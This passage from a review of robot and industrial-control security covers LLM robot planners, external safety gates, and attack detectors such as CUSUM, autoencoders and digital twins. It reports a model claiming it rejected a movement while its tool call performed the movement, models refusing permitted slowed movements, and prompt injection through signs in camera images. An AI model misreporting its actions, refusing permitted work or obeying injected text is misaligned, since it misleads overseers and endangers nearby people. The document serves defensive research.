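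These speeds are not extreme. At 0.5 radians per second, the arm's tip moves at 25 centimetres per second if only the base joint turns and the arm is extended to its full reach of half a metre. But the results show that the arm's speed near a person can depend on which model the owner installs and, with Claude, on chance. An attacker could repeat a request until the model chose a high speed. A fixed speed limit just before the arm's controller would apply to every model and every run.

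The experiment covered one arm and one task, and the models received a sentence describing each hazard rather than camera images. The prompts also contained no speed limit, so the models arguably broke no rule.

Bajrami and colleagues gave their models a rule that the robot could move at no more than 30% of full speed when a person was within 1 metre, and had to stop when the person was within half a metre. They tested four models in 40 sessions of 100 commands each, with simulated sensor readings. They compared sessions in which the model received the whole conversation with sessions in which it received recent messages and a summary of the rest.

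Given the whole conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke none of the safety rules in five sessions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times, and the small open-weight model qwen3:8b 156 times. The summaries reduced qwen3:8b's violations to 51 but raised GPT-4o-mini's to 36. In one case, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a movement, but its tool call carried out the movement at the forbidden speed.

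Models also refused movements that the rule allowed, which is safe but makes a robot less useful to the people near it. Each session contained 17 commands for which the correct response was to reduce the speed to 30%. Gemini was the only model that did this at least once in every session, but when it had the whole conversation, it slowed down for an average of 1.8 of the 17 commands and mostly refused the rest.

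All four are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow such rules better. But a response that takes seconds is too slow for a protective stop. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that ordinary deterministic software should enforce fixed limits, including the speed limit near people. They would use the model for instructions that are hard to express as a number, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first.

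### Putting the check outside the model

Ranathunga and colleagues mapped their 25 rule types onto Cobot-Claw and found at least one rule to detect, prevent and contain each kind of attack. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules or attacked a system protected by them, and they list both as next steps. Other researchers have since tested simpler checks of the same kind.

*Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same planner and prompt with and without a gate between the planner and the robots. The gate is conventional software. Before each step, it checks that the robot has the requested skill, the destination matches the user's request, the step comes next in an approved sequence and the robot's current state allows the step.

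Without the gate, 23% of steps sent to a simulated drone and ground robot were invalid, as were 26% in a test of software for a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The gate let no invalid steps through. The drone and ground robot trials included eight deliberate faults, such as a corrupted position. Without the gate, all eight faulty commands went out, and six made a robot move.

Giving the planner more information did not solve the problem, and sometimes made errors harder to spot. When a user asked for a cube to be taken to a nonexistent "rooftop helipad", a planner with a full list of locations substituted a real location that the user hadn't asked for. The gate rejected the plan because the destination had changed. The test used faults rather than attacks, and the only trials on real robots were two demonstrations.

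Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) did attack their gate in *AuthGuard-R*. They were concerned with actions that are physically safe but unauthorised. For example, a hospital robot might have orders to deliver medicine to Station 101 but see a sign saying that the station has closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 may be safe, so a check only for collisions and excessive speed would allow the trip.

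Their gate compares each proposed action with a mission that the operator signed beforehand. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and limits on time and other quantities. Text in a camera image can influence the model's proposal but cannot change the mission. If the station really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials with injected instructions, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of its 120. The gate rejected all 109 of these actions. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions, but that is too small a sample to estimate how often it would block normal work.

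The perfect score is not very surprising, because the gate compares the fields of an action with the fields of a mission, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. Its errors come from missions that are incomplete or wrong. In an early run, it wrongly approved a return to base because the mission omitted the condition that the battery had to be low. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition. They tested the gate's decisions without a robot or a simulator, so the results don't show how a robot would behave after a rejection.

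Checks that look for dangerous plans in general have a harder task because they have no signed list of permitted actions to compare the plans with. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests several such checks against five kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. All of them substantially reduced the number of hazardous outcomes. RoboGuard, one of the checks, initially missed 82% of violations, but its replanning often steered the robot away from harm, so only 24% of the attacks ended in a hazard.

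A signed mission is also harder to apply to a VLA model, because the model produces movements rather than a plan with a named destination. Limits on speed, force and position still apply, but software would have to work out from the movements whether the robot was doing the right task.

A wrong position estimate can also defeat these gates. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a robot in Room 103 could carry out an action allowed only in Room 101 if its position estimate put it in that room.

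## How does machine learning detect an attack on a physical system?

Certificates and permissions do not check whether a robot's position estimate is correct, yet the gates that check the robot's actions rely on that estimate. An intrusion detector is meant to find false estimates, but it can detect only attacks that disturb the data it monitors.

### What detectors monitor

| Data monitored | Attacks that can show up | Attacks that leave no trace |
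|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Floods, scans, deleted or injected messages, unfamiliar devices | Deceived sensors, and false commands from the usual computer at the usual rate |
| Software on the device | Malicious programs, altered files, unusual processor use | Deceived sensors, and false orders from another computer |
| Physical behaviour | False readings, and movements that do not match the commands | Replayed readings, and false goals that the robot carries out accurately |
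| Independent evidence, such as camera images, sound or power use | Movements that differ from what the robot reports | Wrong movements that the robot reports truthfully |

Traffic detectors use measurements such as packet size, packet count and connection duration. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) reports that a smaller share of packets arrives when an attacker deletes messages, and that traffic surges when an attacker injects them. Drones in a group can also compare their traffic with their neighbours'. But an attacker who replaces messages one for one may barely change the traffic. The forged velocity commands in the TurtleBot experiment hardly affected jitter or packet loss, so the team added a timing watermark.

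Software detectors record which programs run, which files they open and how much processor time they use. They might detect a program that an attacker installed through UniPwn. However, UniPwn gives the attacker administrator rights, so the attacker could switch off a detector on the same computer or falsify its reports.

Physical detectors compare readings with each other or with a model of how the machine moves. If a drone's coordinates put it over a river while its camera shows a car park, one of them is wrong. The main weakness of these detectors is the replay attack, in which an attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back later. The replayed readings are as consistent with each other as the originals were. Stuxnet used this method to hide its damage from the control room. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested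 11 detectors on industrial data, and even the best flagged almost none of the replayed readings.

A camera, microphone or power meter that is not on the robot's network can help expose an attacker who replays the robot's readings, because the attacker would have to falsify that device's data too. However, power and sound sensors need extra hardware and are sensitive to noise, according to *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025).

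### Predict, compare and accumulate

Most detectors of physical attacks build on a method that needs no machine learning. Faisal, Tippenhauer and colleagues (2016) describe its basic form as a monitor that models how sensor readings change over time and looks for anomalies that might reveal false commands or readings.

The warehouse robot already does half of this work. Its state estimator computes a residual r for every position reading. The simple threshold detector treats each residual separately. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) calls this a stateless test. A stateful test keeps a record of past residuals, and the most popular one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

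S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

S starts at zero. In each cycle, the detector adds the size of the new residual and subtracts a fixed allowance b for normal noise. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero, so an attacker can't use a long quiet period to delay the alarm. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

Suppose b is 0.05 metres, the threshold is 0.5 metres, and an attack produces a lasting residual of 0.15 metres. Each reading adds 0.15 and subtracts 0.05, so S rises from zero by 0.10 metres per reading. It equals the threshold at the fifth reading and exceeds it at the sixth, which triggers the alarm. At ten readings a second and 1 metre per second, the robot has by then travelled 0.6 metres. The estimator has added a fifth of each residual to its position estimate, which is now 18 centimetres wrong.

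A stateless detector with a threshold of 10 centimetres would have raised its alarm at the first reading. CUSUM is slower, but it tolerates brief glitches. A single residual of 40 centimetres raises S to only 35 centimetres, and seven readings with no residual bring it back to zero. CUSUM also catches small errors that persist. A lasting residual of 8 centimetres would never trigger the stateless detector, but it adds 3 centimetres to S every cycle and raises the CUSUM alarm at the 17th reading.

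The designer must choose b and the threshold for each machine. If b is smaller than the average residual in normal operation, S climbs even without an attack. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) sets both values from past residuals, while Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, derive settings that produce a chosen false-alarm rate. With any settings, a residual that stays at or below b never raises the alarm. Slowly drifting false readings can therefore keep a residual detector silent for a long time, as *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) points out.

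CUSUM's memory also affects when the alarm ends. When the laser system has a constant 50-centimetre error, the stateless alarm stops within a second. CUSUM raises its alarm at the second reading and, unless the designer resets S after an alarm, keeps it on for almost four seconds. It then stops too, although the estimate is still wrong by half a metre.

### What learning adds

For a cart in a straight aisle, speed multiplied by time predicts the next position well. An accurate formula is much harder to write for an arm with six joints or a drone in gusty wind. A neural network can learn the prediction from recordings of sensor readings and commands, and the detector can still apply CUSUM to the network's residuals. The network needs only recordings of normal operation, but they have to cover the robot's full range of work. If the warehouse robot never carried a heavy load during training,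 its first heavy load may look like an attack.

An autoencoder learns which readings belong together. It is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. For example, the wheel encoders and the laser scanner both show how fast the warehouse robot is moving, so the network can store a single speed for both. If an attacker falsifies the laser readings, that one number can no longer reproduce both sensors' data, and the rebuilt values differ from the real ones. The detector's score is the size of this reconstruction error:

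score = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the set of readings and x̂ is the network's reconstruction. The network is again trained on normal recordings, but the designer also needs separate data to choose the score that should raise an alarm. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) chose it by balancing missed attacks against false alarms, which requires some labelled attacks. Its deep autoencoder had an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for a simpler one. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the detection rate), and a perfect detector scores 1. The deep autoencoder also had a lower false-alarm rate, 1.1% compared with 1.7%.

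A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of normal operation and attacks, which can help a great deal when the attack is familiar. *Securing Swarms* (2025) describes a simulation in which attackers flooded ROS 2 topics with messages. A supervised network reached 97% accuracy, while an autoencoder that learned without labels reached 64%. But floods are easy to stage and label. A classifier has less evidence to use when an attack resembles none of its examples, and there are few recordings of real attacks on robots.

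*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites this shortage as a reason so many industrial detectors are trained only on normal data, and concludes that no family of detectors is best everywhere. Sabouri lists three scores of 97% to 99% for learned traffic detectors, but only one comes from ROS 2 traffic, and that traffic consists of generic scenarios. These scores don't show how a detector would perform on a particular robot at work.

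Federated training lets a fleet of robots train a shared detector without collecting all their recordings in one place. Each robot trains a copy of the detector on its own data and sends only the changes in the detector's parameters to a server. The server averages these changes and sends the updated detector back to every robot.

Zeng (2025), in *A Contrastive Federated Semi-Supervised Learning Intrusion Detection Framework*, adapted this to robots that cannot label their own data. The simulated robots together had about 69,000 unlabelled traffic records. Each robot made slightly and heavily altered copies of its own records, and its model learned to recognise which copies came from the same original. The server then used 50,000 labelled records to teach the combined model which patterns were attacks. The trained model classified 80.8% of test records correctly. However, all the records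 came from NSL-KDD, a general network-traffic benchmark, so the test included no robot messages or sensor readings.

A compromised robot can also send updates that make every robot's detector worse. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) therefore recommends that the server authenticate each drone, look for unusual updates, and test the combined detector on separate data before the fleet uses it.

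### A camera that checks a robot arm

Aftabi and colleagues tested an overhead camera as a source of independent evidence about an industrial arm at the University of South Carolina. The arm repeated a task from a small assembly line that assembles and disassembles a four-part model rocket. The camera, which the arm's controller could not influence, took 30 pictures a second, and the team matched each picture to the joint angles the arm reported at that moment. One cycle lasted about 21 seconds, or 634 pictures.

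The detector, ViSTR-GP, separates the arm from the background in each picture and uses a simple learned formula to estimate the six joint angles from the arm's outline. The residual is the difference between the reported and estimated angles. The formula's typical error was 2.8 degrees. In a single joint, an error of that size would shift a point half a metre from the joint by 2.4 centimetres, so the estimates seem too coarse to reveal a deviation of a few millimetres.

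Detection can still work because the arm repeats the same movement, so much of the error recurs at the same point in every cycle. ViSTR-GP learns the normal residual at each moment with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty. It then applies a chi-squared test, which scales each joint's deviation by its normal variation and combines all six, and raises an alarm if the total is too large.

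ViSTR-GP learned from ten normal cycles and no attacks. The team then reprogrammed the arm so that its gripper ended up 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres too low, while the detector received joint angles replayed from a normal cycle. They ran each version three times. A person watching can't see the smallest deviation, but it equals the 2-millimetre tolerance of the parts. ViSTR-GP raised alarms earlier and more often than three alternative designs at every size of deviation. For the two smallest, alarms began almost immediately after the attack started.

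The team accepted false alarms on 0.5% of pictures, or about three per normal cycle and 540 an hour. A factory would probably wait for several alarms in a row before stopping the arm, which would lengthen the delay. The team also used the same ten cycles to fit the model and set the false-alarm rate, so the rate on new cycles could be higher.

The study covered one arm and one task. The Gaussian process would have no regular cycle to learn if the robot did something different each time, and the camera needs recalibration if it moves. ViSTR-GP would probably also miss an attacker who reprogrammed the arm but let it report its real joint angles, because the reported angles would match the camera image.

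When a small neural network replaced the simple formula, the typical error rose from 2.8 to 6.2 degrees and the alarms came later.

### False satellite signals on drones and cars

Learning made a larger difference on quadrotors (four-rotor drones). In *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared CUSUM with several learned detectors, including their own, QUADFormer. It feeds residuals from the drone's state estimator to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The transformer looks for patterns across a whole sequence of residuals instead of adding up their sizes, as CUSUM does.

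An earlier and longer account, *QUADFormer* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), describes the data. The team collected 83,700 samples for training and 18,700 for testing, with attacks in about 12% of the time steps, and labelled a small part of the training data. Across eight combinations of drone model, noise and attack, QUADFormer's F1 score ranged from 0.91 to 0.94. CUSUM scored from 0.64 to 0.76, and the other learned detectors from 0.72 to 0.87.

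In one of these combinations, CUSUM had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.64, while QUADFormer had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.93. If 120 of every 1,000 time steps were under attack, CUSUM would flag about 77 of them and raise about 35 false alarms, while QUADFormer would flag about 112 and raise about 10.

CUSUM scores low partly because it keeps raising the alarm after an attack ends. By then, the false readings have pulled the estimate away from the true position, so accurate readings disagree with it by about as much as the false ones did at first. The scoring counts each time step with such an alarm as an error, but an operator might not mind, because the estimate is still wrong. QUADFormer had also trained on labelled examples of the same kind of attack, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the two would perform on attacks that neither was prepared for.

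The team also flew a real drone outdoors and broadcast fake satellite signals to it. QUADFormer took about one second to process the residuals, and the drone kept using the false position until it finished. Wang and colleagues considered this delay acceptable for their flights. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 10 metres in that time, which could be too far near a building.

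F1 doesn't measure how long a detector takes to detect an attack, so the detector with the best score can be slow. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) compared learned detectors of false satellite positions in self-driving cars. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had the highest F1 score but took substantially longer to detect attacks than the paper's method. On a second set of recordings, the paper's method scored well on individual readings, but its alarm rule missed one of the four attacks.

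### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of a particular machine that runs alongside it and tracks its state. For attack detection, the twin predicts what the sensors should report. The warehouse robot's motion model is a very simple version of the same idea.

In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) built a learned digital twin and tested it on three industrial datasets. The twin was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, trained only on normal operation. It used the last 50 time steps to predict the next 1, 3, 5 and 10. A second model learned how the prediction errors normally vary and scored how unusual each new set of errors was. CUSUM then added up those scores over time, so a brief disturbance did not raise an alarm.

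Attackers may also delay or block the data sent to a twin, so the team repeated the tests with the twin's input delayed by ten steps.

| Data | Twin's input | Attacks detected | Average delay | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, a water treatment testbed | On time | 35 of 35 | 22 steps | 1.38% |
| SWaT | Late | 35 of 35 | 26 steps | 1.65% |
| HAI, an industrial control testbed | On time | 48 of 50 | 28 steps | 0.48% |
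| HAI | Late | 49 of 50 | 44 steps | 1.67% |
| BATADAL, a simulated water network | On time | 2 of 5 | 10 steps | 0.50% |
| BATADAL | Late | 4 of 5 | 12 steps | 1.67% |

The twin detected nearly every attack on the two testbeds, even with late data. On BATADAL, detection rose from two of the five attacks to four when data arrived late, which led Kampourakis and colleagues to suggest that late input can make attacks easier to notice. Five attacks are weak evidence for this, and the false-alarm rate also more than tripled. Because a single alarm at any point during an attack counted as a detection, a detector that raises more alarms for any reason will detect more attacks by this measure.

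A delay of 22 steps might not matter in a water plant, where tanks fill slowly. The warehouse robot runs at ten steps a second, so the same delay would last 2.2 seconds, during which it would travel 2.2 metres. The robot would need a twin that reacts faster, and these tests don't show whether this one could.

Other twins have detected attacks sooner than purely learned detectors. In simulated wind-power converters, *Distributed Snitch Digital Twin-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a delay of 100 steps for its twin, 400 for a detector based on reinforcement learning and 600 for a neural network. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) tested a twin that needs no training. On the HAI data, an autoencoder and another learned detector flagged more of the individual attacked readings than the twin, but raised a very large number of false alarms.

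Digital twins can also supply the labelled attacks that classifiers lack, because a simulated robot can crash without hurting anyone. *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how to connect a robot's real control software to a simulator and inject faults such as false satellite positions or frozen sensors. The setup records the software's internal activity together with the robot's simulated movements, so a detector could learn from both. The paper uses an industrial controller as its case study and presents the robot version as an adaptation.

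The US Defense Logistics Agency has a similar plan for equipment at its sites. In *Cyber Digital Twin-Informed Zero Trust Architecture*, Humphrey, a program manager at the agency, proposes generating attack data in a digital twin, training detectors on that data, and using zero trust controls to contain whatever the detectors find. So far the agency has built only the network segmentation, and it plans to add the twin and detectors later.

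### When a simple detector does better

Blakely's tests of 11 detectors give reason not to choose the most complex one. The data came from a simulated chemical process and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 channels of measurements and commands. Blakely trained every detector on unaltered recordings, then added nine kinds of simulated attack to the data from the sodium loop. Each detector could raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

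On the sodium loop, the best classical method flagged every attacked reading for seven of the nine attacks. One classical method, principal component analysis, learns how measurements normally rise and fall together and flags combinations that break the pattern. The two neural detectors, an autoencoder and an LSTM, never flagged more than 12% of the attacked readings on the loop, although they did much better against some attacks in the simulator. Blakely did not tune any detector to a particular process, so a specialist might have improved the neural ones. The comparison also takes the best of four classical methods but of only two neural ones.

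This result seems to contradict the drone study, probably because the machines behave very differently. The sodium loop was in a steady state in 96% of the recorded segments, and a simple description of normal operation is accurate when little changes. A quadrotor turns, climbs and brakes, so its normal residuals vary much more. A warehouse robot in a straight aisle behaves more like the sodium loop, so its owner could reasonably start with CUSUM and add a learned detector only if it catches attacks that CUSUM misses.

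What a detector measures can matter more than whether it uses a neural network. One of Blakely's classical methods, change-point detection, measures how quickly readings change. It detected four kinds of attack perfectly but did no better than chance when an attack shifted readings by a constant amount, because the differences between consecutive readings stayed the same. When an attack froze sensors at a false value, the method gave them lower anomaly scores than healthy sensors, because a frozen sensor has no noise. Principal component analysis, which uses the values themselves, separated the frozen readings from normal ones perfectly.

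## How often do these detectors miss attacks or raise false alarms?

Most published detection scores come from recordings in which researchers staged many attacks in a short time. A working robot may go for months without an attack, and a much larger share of the same detector's alarms will then be false.

### Rare attacks and frequent checks

Suppose a detector checks a robot's data 50 times a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal checks. It makes 180,000 checks an hour, so it raises 180 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds on average. The alarms may come in bursts, and a single 3.6-second disturbance, such as crossing a rough patch of floor, could account for all 180.

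Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on how common attacks are. Many detectors judge data in windows, which are short stretches of time. If p is the share of windows that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one window in 10,000 contains an attack, and the detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million windows, it flags 99 of the 100 that contain attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. A perfect detection rate would add only one correct alarm. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

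This problem usually doesn't show up in tests because test data contains so many attacks. *ROSPaCe* (Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) presents a ROS 2 dataset in which 78% of the records come from attacks. With that mix, 99.7% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

### New kinds of attack

A classifier trained on labelled attacks may recognise only those attacks. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues tested this in *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), using traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline that included 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data of three published detectors and measured how many packets from that category the detectors still flagged.

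A random forest, which combines many decision trees, flagged 97.8% of the packets that carried malicious parameter changes when its training included such attacks, and 2.2% when it didn't. A neural network's detection rate for malicious state commands, which switch equipment into a different state, fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when its training left out those attacks.

Some attacks were easy to detect even when the detectors hadn't trained on them. The random forest and the neural network flagged almost every packet in one category, which sends devices malicious function codes that normal traffic doesn't contain. Some scans also used unfamiliar codes, but only the random forest recognised those scans without training on them. Both detectors recognised absurd pressure readings, such as 6.9 × 10³¹. But all three detectors did much worse on an attack missing from their training data that sent false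 pressures mostly within the normal range. A robot position reading that is wrong by half a metre is similar, because the robot could be in the false position.

These results are for supervised classifiers. Detectors trained only on normal data have no attack examples to memorise, but Kus and colleagues note that such detectors generally miss more attacks and raise more false alarms.

Familiar attacks can also be hard to detect when the test resembles real use. Puccetti and colleagues first shuffled their ROS 2 records and split them randomly between training and testing. XGBoost classified 99.6% of the test records correctly. But shuffling puts records from the same attack into both groups, and most of the records come from floods, which generate huge numbers of packets.

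The team then kept each attack sequence whole and allowed only one false alarm per 10,000 normal records. XGBoost now detected 160 of 162 network scans and 65 of 105 floods of one type. It detected only 3 of 40 attacks that crash ROS 2 nodes and 2 of 78 that redirect a node's traffic. It took an average of 13 seconds to detect the 65 floods, and the warehouse robot would travel 13 metres in that time.

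Better test methods have spread slowly. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies that together cover 83 industrial datasets. Fewer than half of the studies carefully separated training data from test data, and none reported testing on continuously arriving data.

### Credit for a single alarm

For years, many researchers scored detectors with a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. They reasoned that one alert is enough for an operator to act.

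The rule rewards luck. Suppose a detector flags 1% of moments at random, and every attack lasts 500 moments. The chance that it flags at least one moment of a given attack is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Point adjustment therefore gives it a detection rate of 99.3% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If attacks fill 12% of the recording, its F1 score is about 0.96.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on datasets from two testbeds, SWaT (water treatment) and WADI (water distribution). It compared seven published detectors with random scores and with an untrained neural network. The graph deviation network (GDN), which learns how sensors relate to each other, was the best of the seven.

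| Detector | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, plain F1 | WADI, adjusted F1 | WADI, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| GDN | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat every published detector on both datasets. Without it, the random scores did badly, as they should, but the untrained network still beat five of the seven trained detectors on SWaT. Many of the anomalies are sudden jumps in a reading, so the size of the readings alone is enough to detect them.

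Kim and colleagues proposed crediting the whole attack only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it. Other researchers introduced further replacements. Lyu (2026) tested these replacements in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, using 250 recordings from a standard archive and five other collections. Lyu checked how often random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's result.

In a single run, random detectors mostly scored poorly on the replacement measures. On some measures, they scored well if a researcher could try several and report only the best. On Affiliation-F1, a lenient measure that gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, random detectors scored this highly on 11% of the archive's recordings after one try and 98% after the best of 41. On a measure based on precision and recall, the share rose only from 2% to 8%. A random detector's precision cannot rise far above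 the share of moments that are anomalous, so repeated tries gain little. Lyu recommends measures of this kind and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they made.

Long alarms can similarly inflate detection rates. Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, tested their detector on ProvICS, a dataset from a testbed with real controllers and a simulated chemical reactor. The detector combined data from the supervisory computer, the controller, the network and the physical process. Its detection rate for attack actions was 96.3% when any overlap with an alarm counted, but 12.3% when each alarm could count for only one action. The detector raised an average of 1.3 alarms per test, and the longest lasted 3.8 hours.

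The stricter count is deliberately harsh, since one continuous alarm could be a reasonable response to one continuous intrusion. But an alarm that stays on for hours does little to help an operator find out what the attacker did or when.

### Thresholds and recordings

Kim and colleagues also found that researchers commonly chose a detector's threshold after looking at the test data, or reported the threshold with the best F1. A robot's owner can't do either, because the attacks haven't happened yet. In 2026, Lyu still described the best-F1 method as standard.

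Ozbek and colleagues set their threshold in advance so that 1.4% of the windows in a normal recording would exceed it. But in the separate recording that contained the attacks, the combined detector was in alarm during 93% to 95% of the windows without a labelled attack. Some of those windows may contain the after-effects of attacks, so not all of these alarms are necessarily false.

The two recordings differed even before any attack began. Using only computer, controller or network data, the detectors could almost perfectly distinguish normal windows in one recording from pre-attack windows in the other. A detector could therefore score well just by identifying which recording a window came from.

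The team measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack window a higher score than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the normal windows came from the same recording as the attacks, AUC fell by as much as 0.54, enough to take even a perfect detector below 0.5. Network data had looked like the best single source, but physical data was best in this comparison.

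Differences in how the reactor was operating may explain part of the gap, but the team could not isolate the cause. On the HAI testbed's data, the effect was much smaller, and its direction sometimes depended on which normal recording the team used. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the effect for each dataset.

The choice of score also matters to plant operators buying a detector, who usually don't know which score the vendor optimised for. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes tests in Aachen of ways to convert sensor readings into categories for a detector. One method had the best accuracy, another had the best recall, and a third did best when timing also counted.

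### Robot and industrial datasets

Public data on attacked robots is limited. *ROSIDS23* (Değirmenci, Kırca and colleagues, 2023) provides data recorded from a laboratory robot arm running ROS 1. *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (2025) describes two drone datasets, UAV_IDS and a smaller one from a DJI Tello. The table compares these with the main industrial datasets.

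| Dataset | Machine | Size | Attacks | Main gap for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSPaCe | ROS 2 camera system for trams | 30.2 million records over 4 days | 6 types: scans and denial of service | The system doesn't move itself |
| ROSIDS23 | Robot arm | 62,511 normal and 74,170 attack records | 4 types, mostly floods | Network traffic only |
| UAV_IDS | Three consumer drones | 98,736 records | Many types under one label | Wi-Fi traffic only |
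| Tello set | Small teaching drone | 33,102 records | Several types, with network and physical data | One drone model |
| Gas pipeline | Laboratory pipeline | 274,628 packets, 22% from attacks | 35 types | One pressure loop |
| SWaT | Small water treatment plant | 11 days, 51 sensors | 36 or 41, depending on the count | Slow process |
| WADI | Small water distribution system | 16 days, 123 sensors and actuators | 15 attack periods | Slow process |
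| ProvICS | Real controllers, simulated reactor | 73 hours | 32 actions in 4 campaigns | Normal and attack data recorded separately |

ROSPaCe is useful for measuring how long detection takes, because the attacker's computer repeatedly waited through 30 seconds of normal operation and then attacked. But the target ran Foxy, an old version of ROS 2, and ROS 2's developers have since changed the system so that the attacks no longer work.

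None of these results cover legged robots. Sabouri found no intrusion dataset for four-legged robots and says it is unknown how well generic detectors perform on them. A walking robot's normal motion includes constant impacts and balance corrections that don't appear in training data from wheeled robots.

Industrial data is more plentiful, but 85.5% of the datasets reviewed by Kampourakis and colleagues concentrate on the late stage of an attack, when the intruder is already disrupting equipment. Only 8.4% follow an attack from office computers through to machinery, and 15.7% come from real operations. A detector trained on such data has little chance to learn the signs that appear early in an attack, when there is still time to prevent harm.

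Researchers can generate more attacks automatically. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) contrasts 36 hand-designed attacks on SWaT with 117,960 that software generated from patterns in plant data. The larger set tests a detector much more broadly, but its attacks still apply only to that one plant. Wolsing (2026) finds that industrial detection research remains fragmented, with methods built for particular protocols or processes even though industrial systems are rarely identical.

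Field results would answer much of this question, but they are scarce. *Longitudinal Behavioural Analysis of Industrial IoT Network Traffic Using Passive Monitoring* (2026) followed a factory's production-line network for three months and notes that few studies observe real industrial networks for that long. Sabouri classifies learned intrusion detectors for robots as validated in the laboratory. Their false-alarm counts over months of ordinary work are extrapolated from short tests.

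### When normal behaviour changes

A detector compares a robot's current behavior with its past behavior, and this comparison becomes less accurate over time. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) points out that industrial equipment wears and that operators' procedures and the surroundings change. A heavier load makes a robot accelerate and brake differently. A software update that doubles the rate of status messages may look like the start of a flooding attack.

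A harmless change can set off an alarm. Suppose the warehouse robot's owner recoats the floor, and the wheels now slip so that the robot covers only 88 centimetres for every metre the encoders measure. Each prediction is then 1.2 centimetres too far ahead. Because the estimator corrects only a fifth of the residual each cycle, the residual settles at 6 centimetres. The CUSUM detector subtracts an allowance of 5 centimetres from each cycle's residual and adds up what remains, with an alarm threshold of 50 centimetres. It raises an alarm after about six seconds of driving and keeps it on while the robot drives.

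The owner could stop the false alarms by raising the allowance to 7 centimetres. But an attack that produces a lasting residual of 8 centimetres would then set off the alarm at the 51st reading instead of the 17th, and one that produces 7 centimetres or less would never set it off. Correcting the motion model for the slip would be better, because it removes the extra residual and lets the owner keep the old allowance.

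Retraining a learned detector involves the same choice, but the owner can't see it as easily. Retraining on fresh recordings of the new floor reduces false alarms there. But if the recordings also contain an attack that nobody noticed, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. If they cover only the new floor, the detector may raise false alarms when the robot returns to the old one.

The false alarm rate also depends on how much fresh data the owner uses to recalibrate the threshold. Ozbek and colleagues recalculated their threshold many times from random resamples of the same normal recording, without changing the detector. The detector that combined computer, controller and network data raised false alarms on 13% to 94% of non-attack windows, depending on the resample. An owner who recalibrates from a short recording could get either result by chance, so a new threshold needs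 testing on separate normal data before use.

### Reducing the errors

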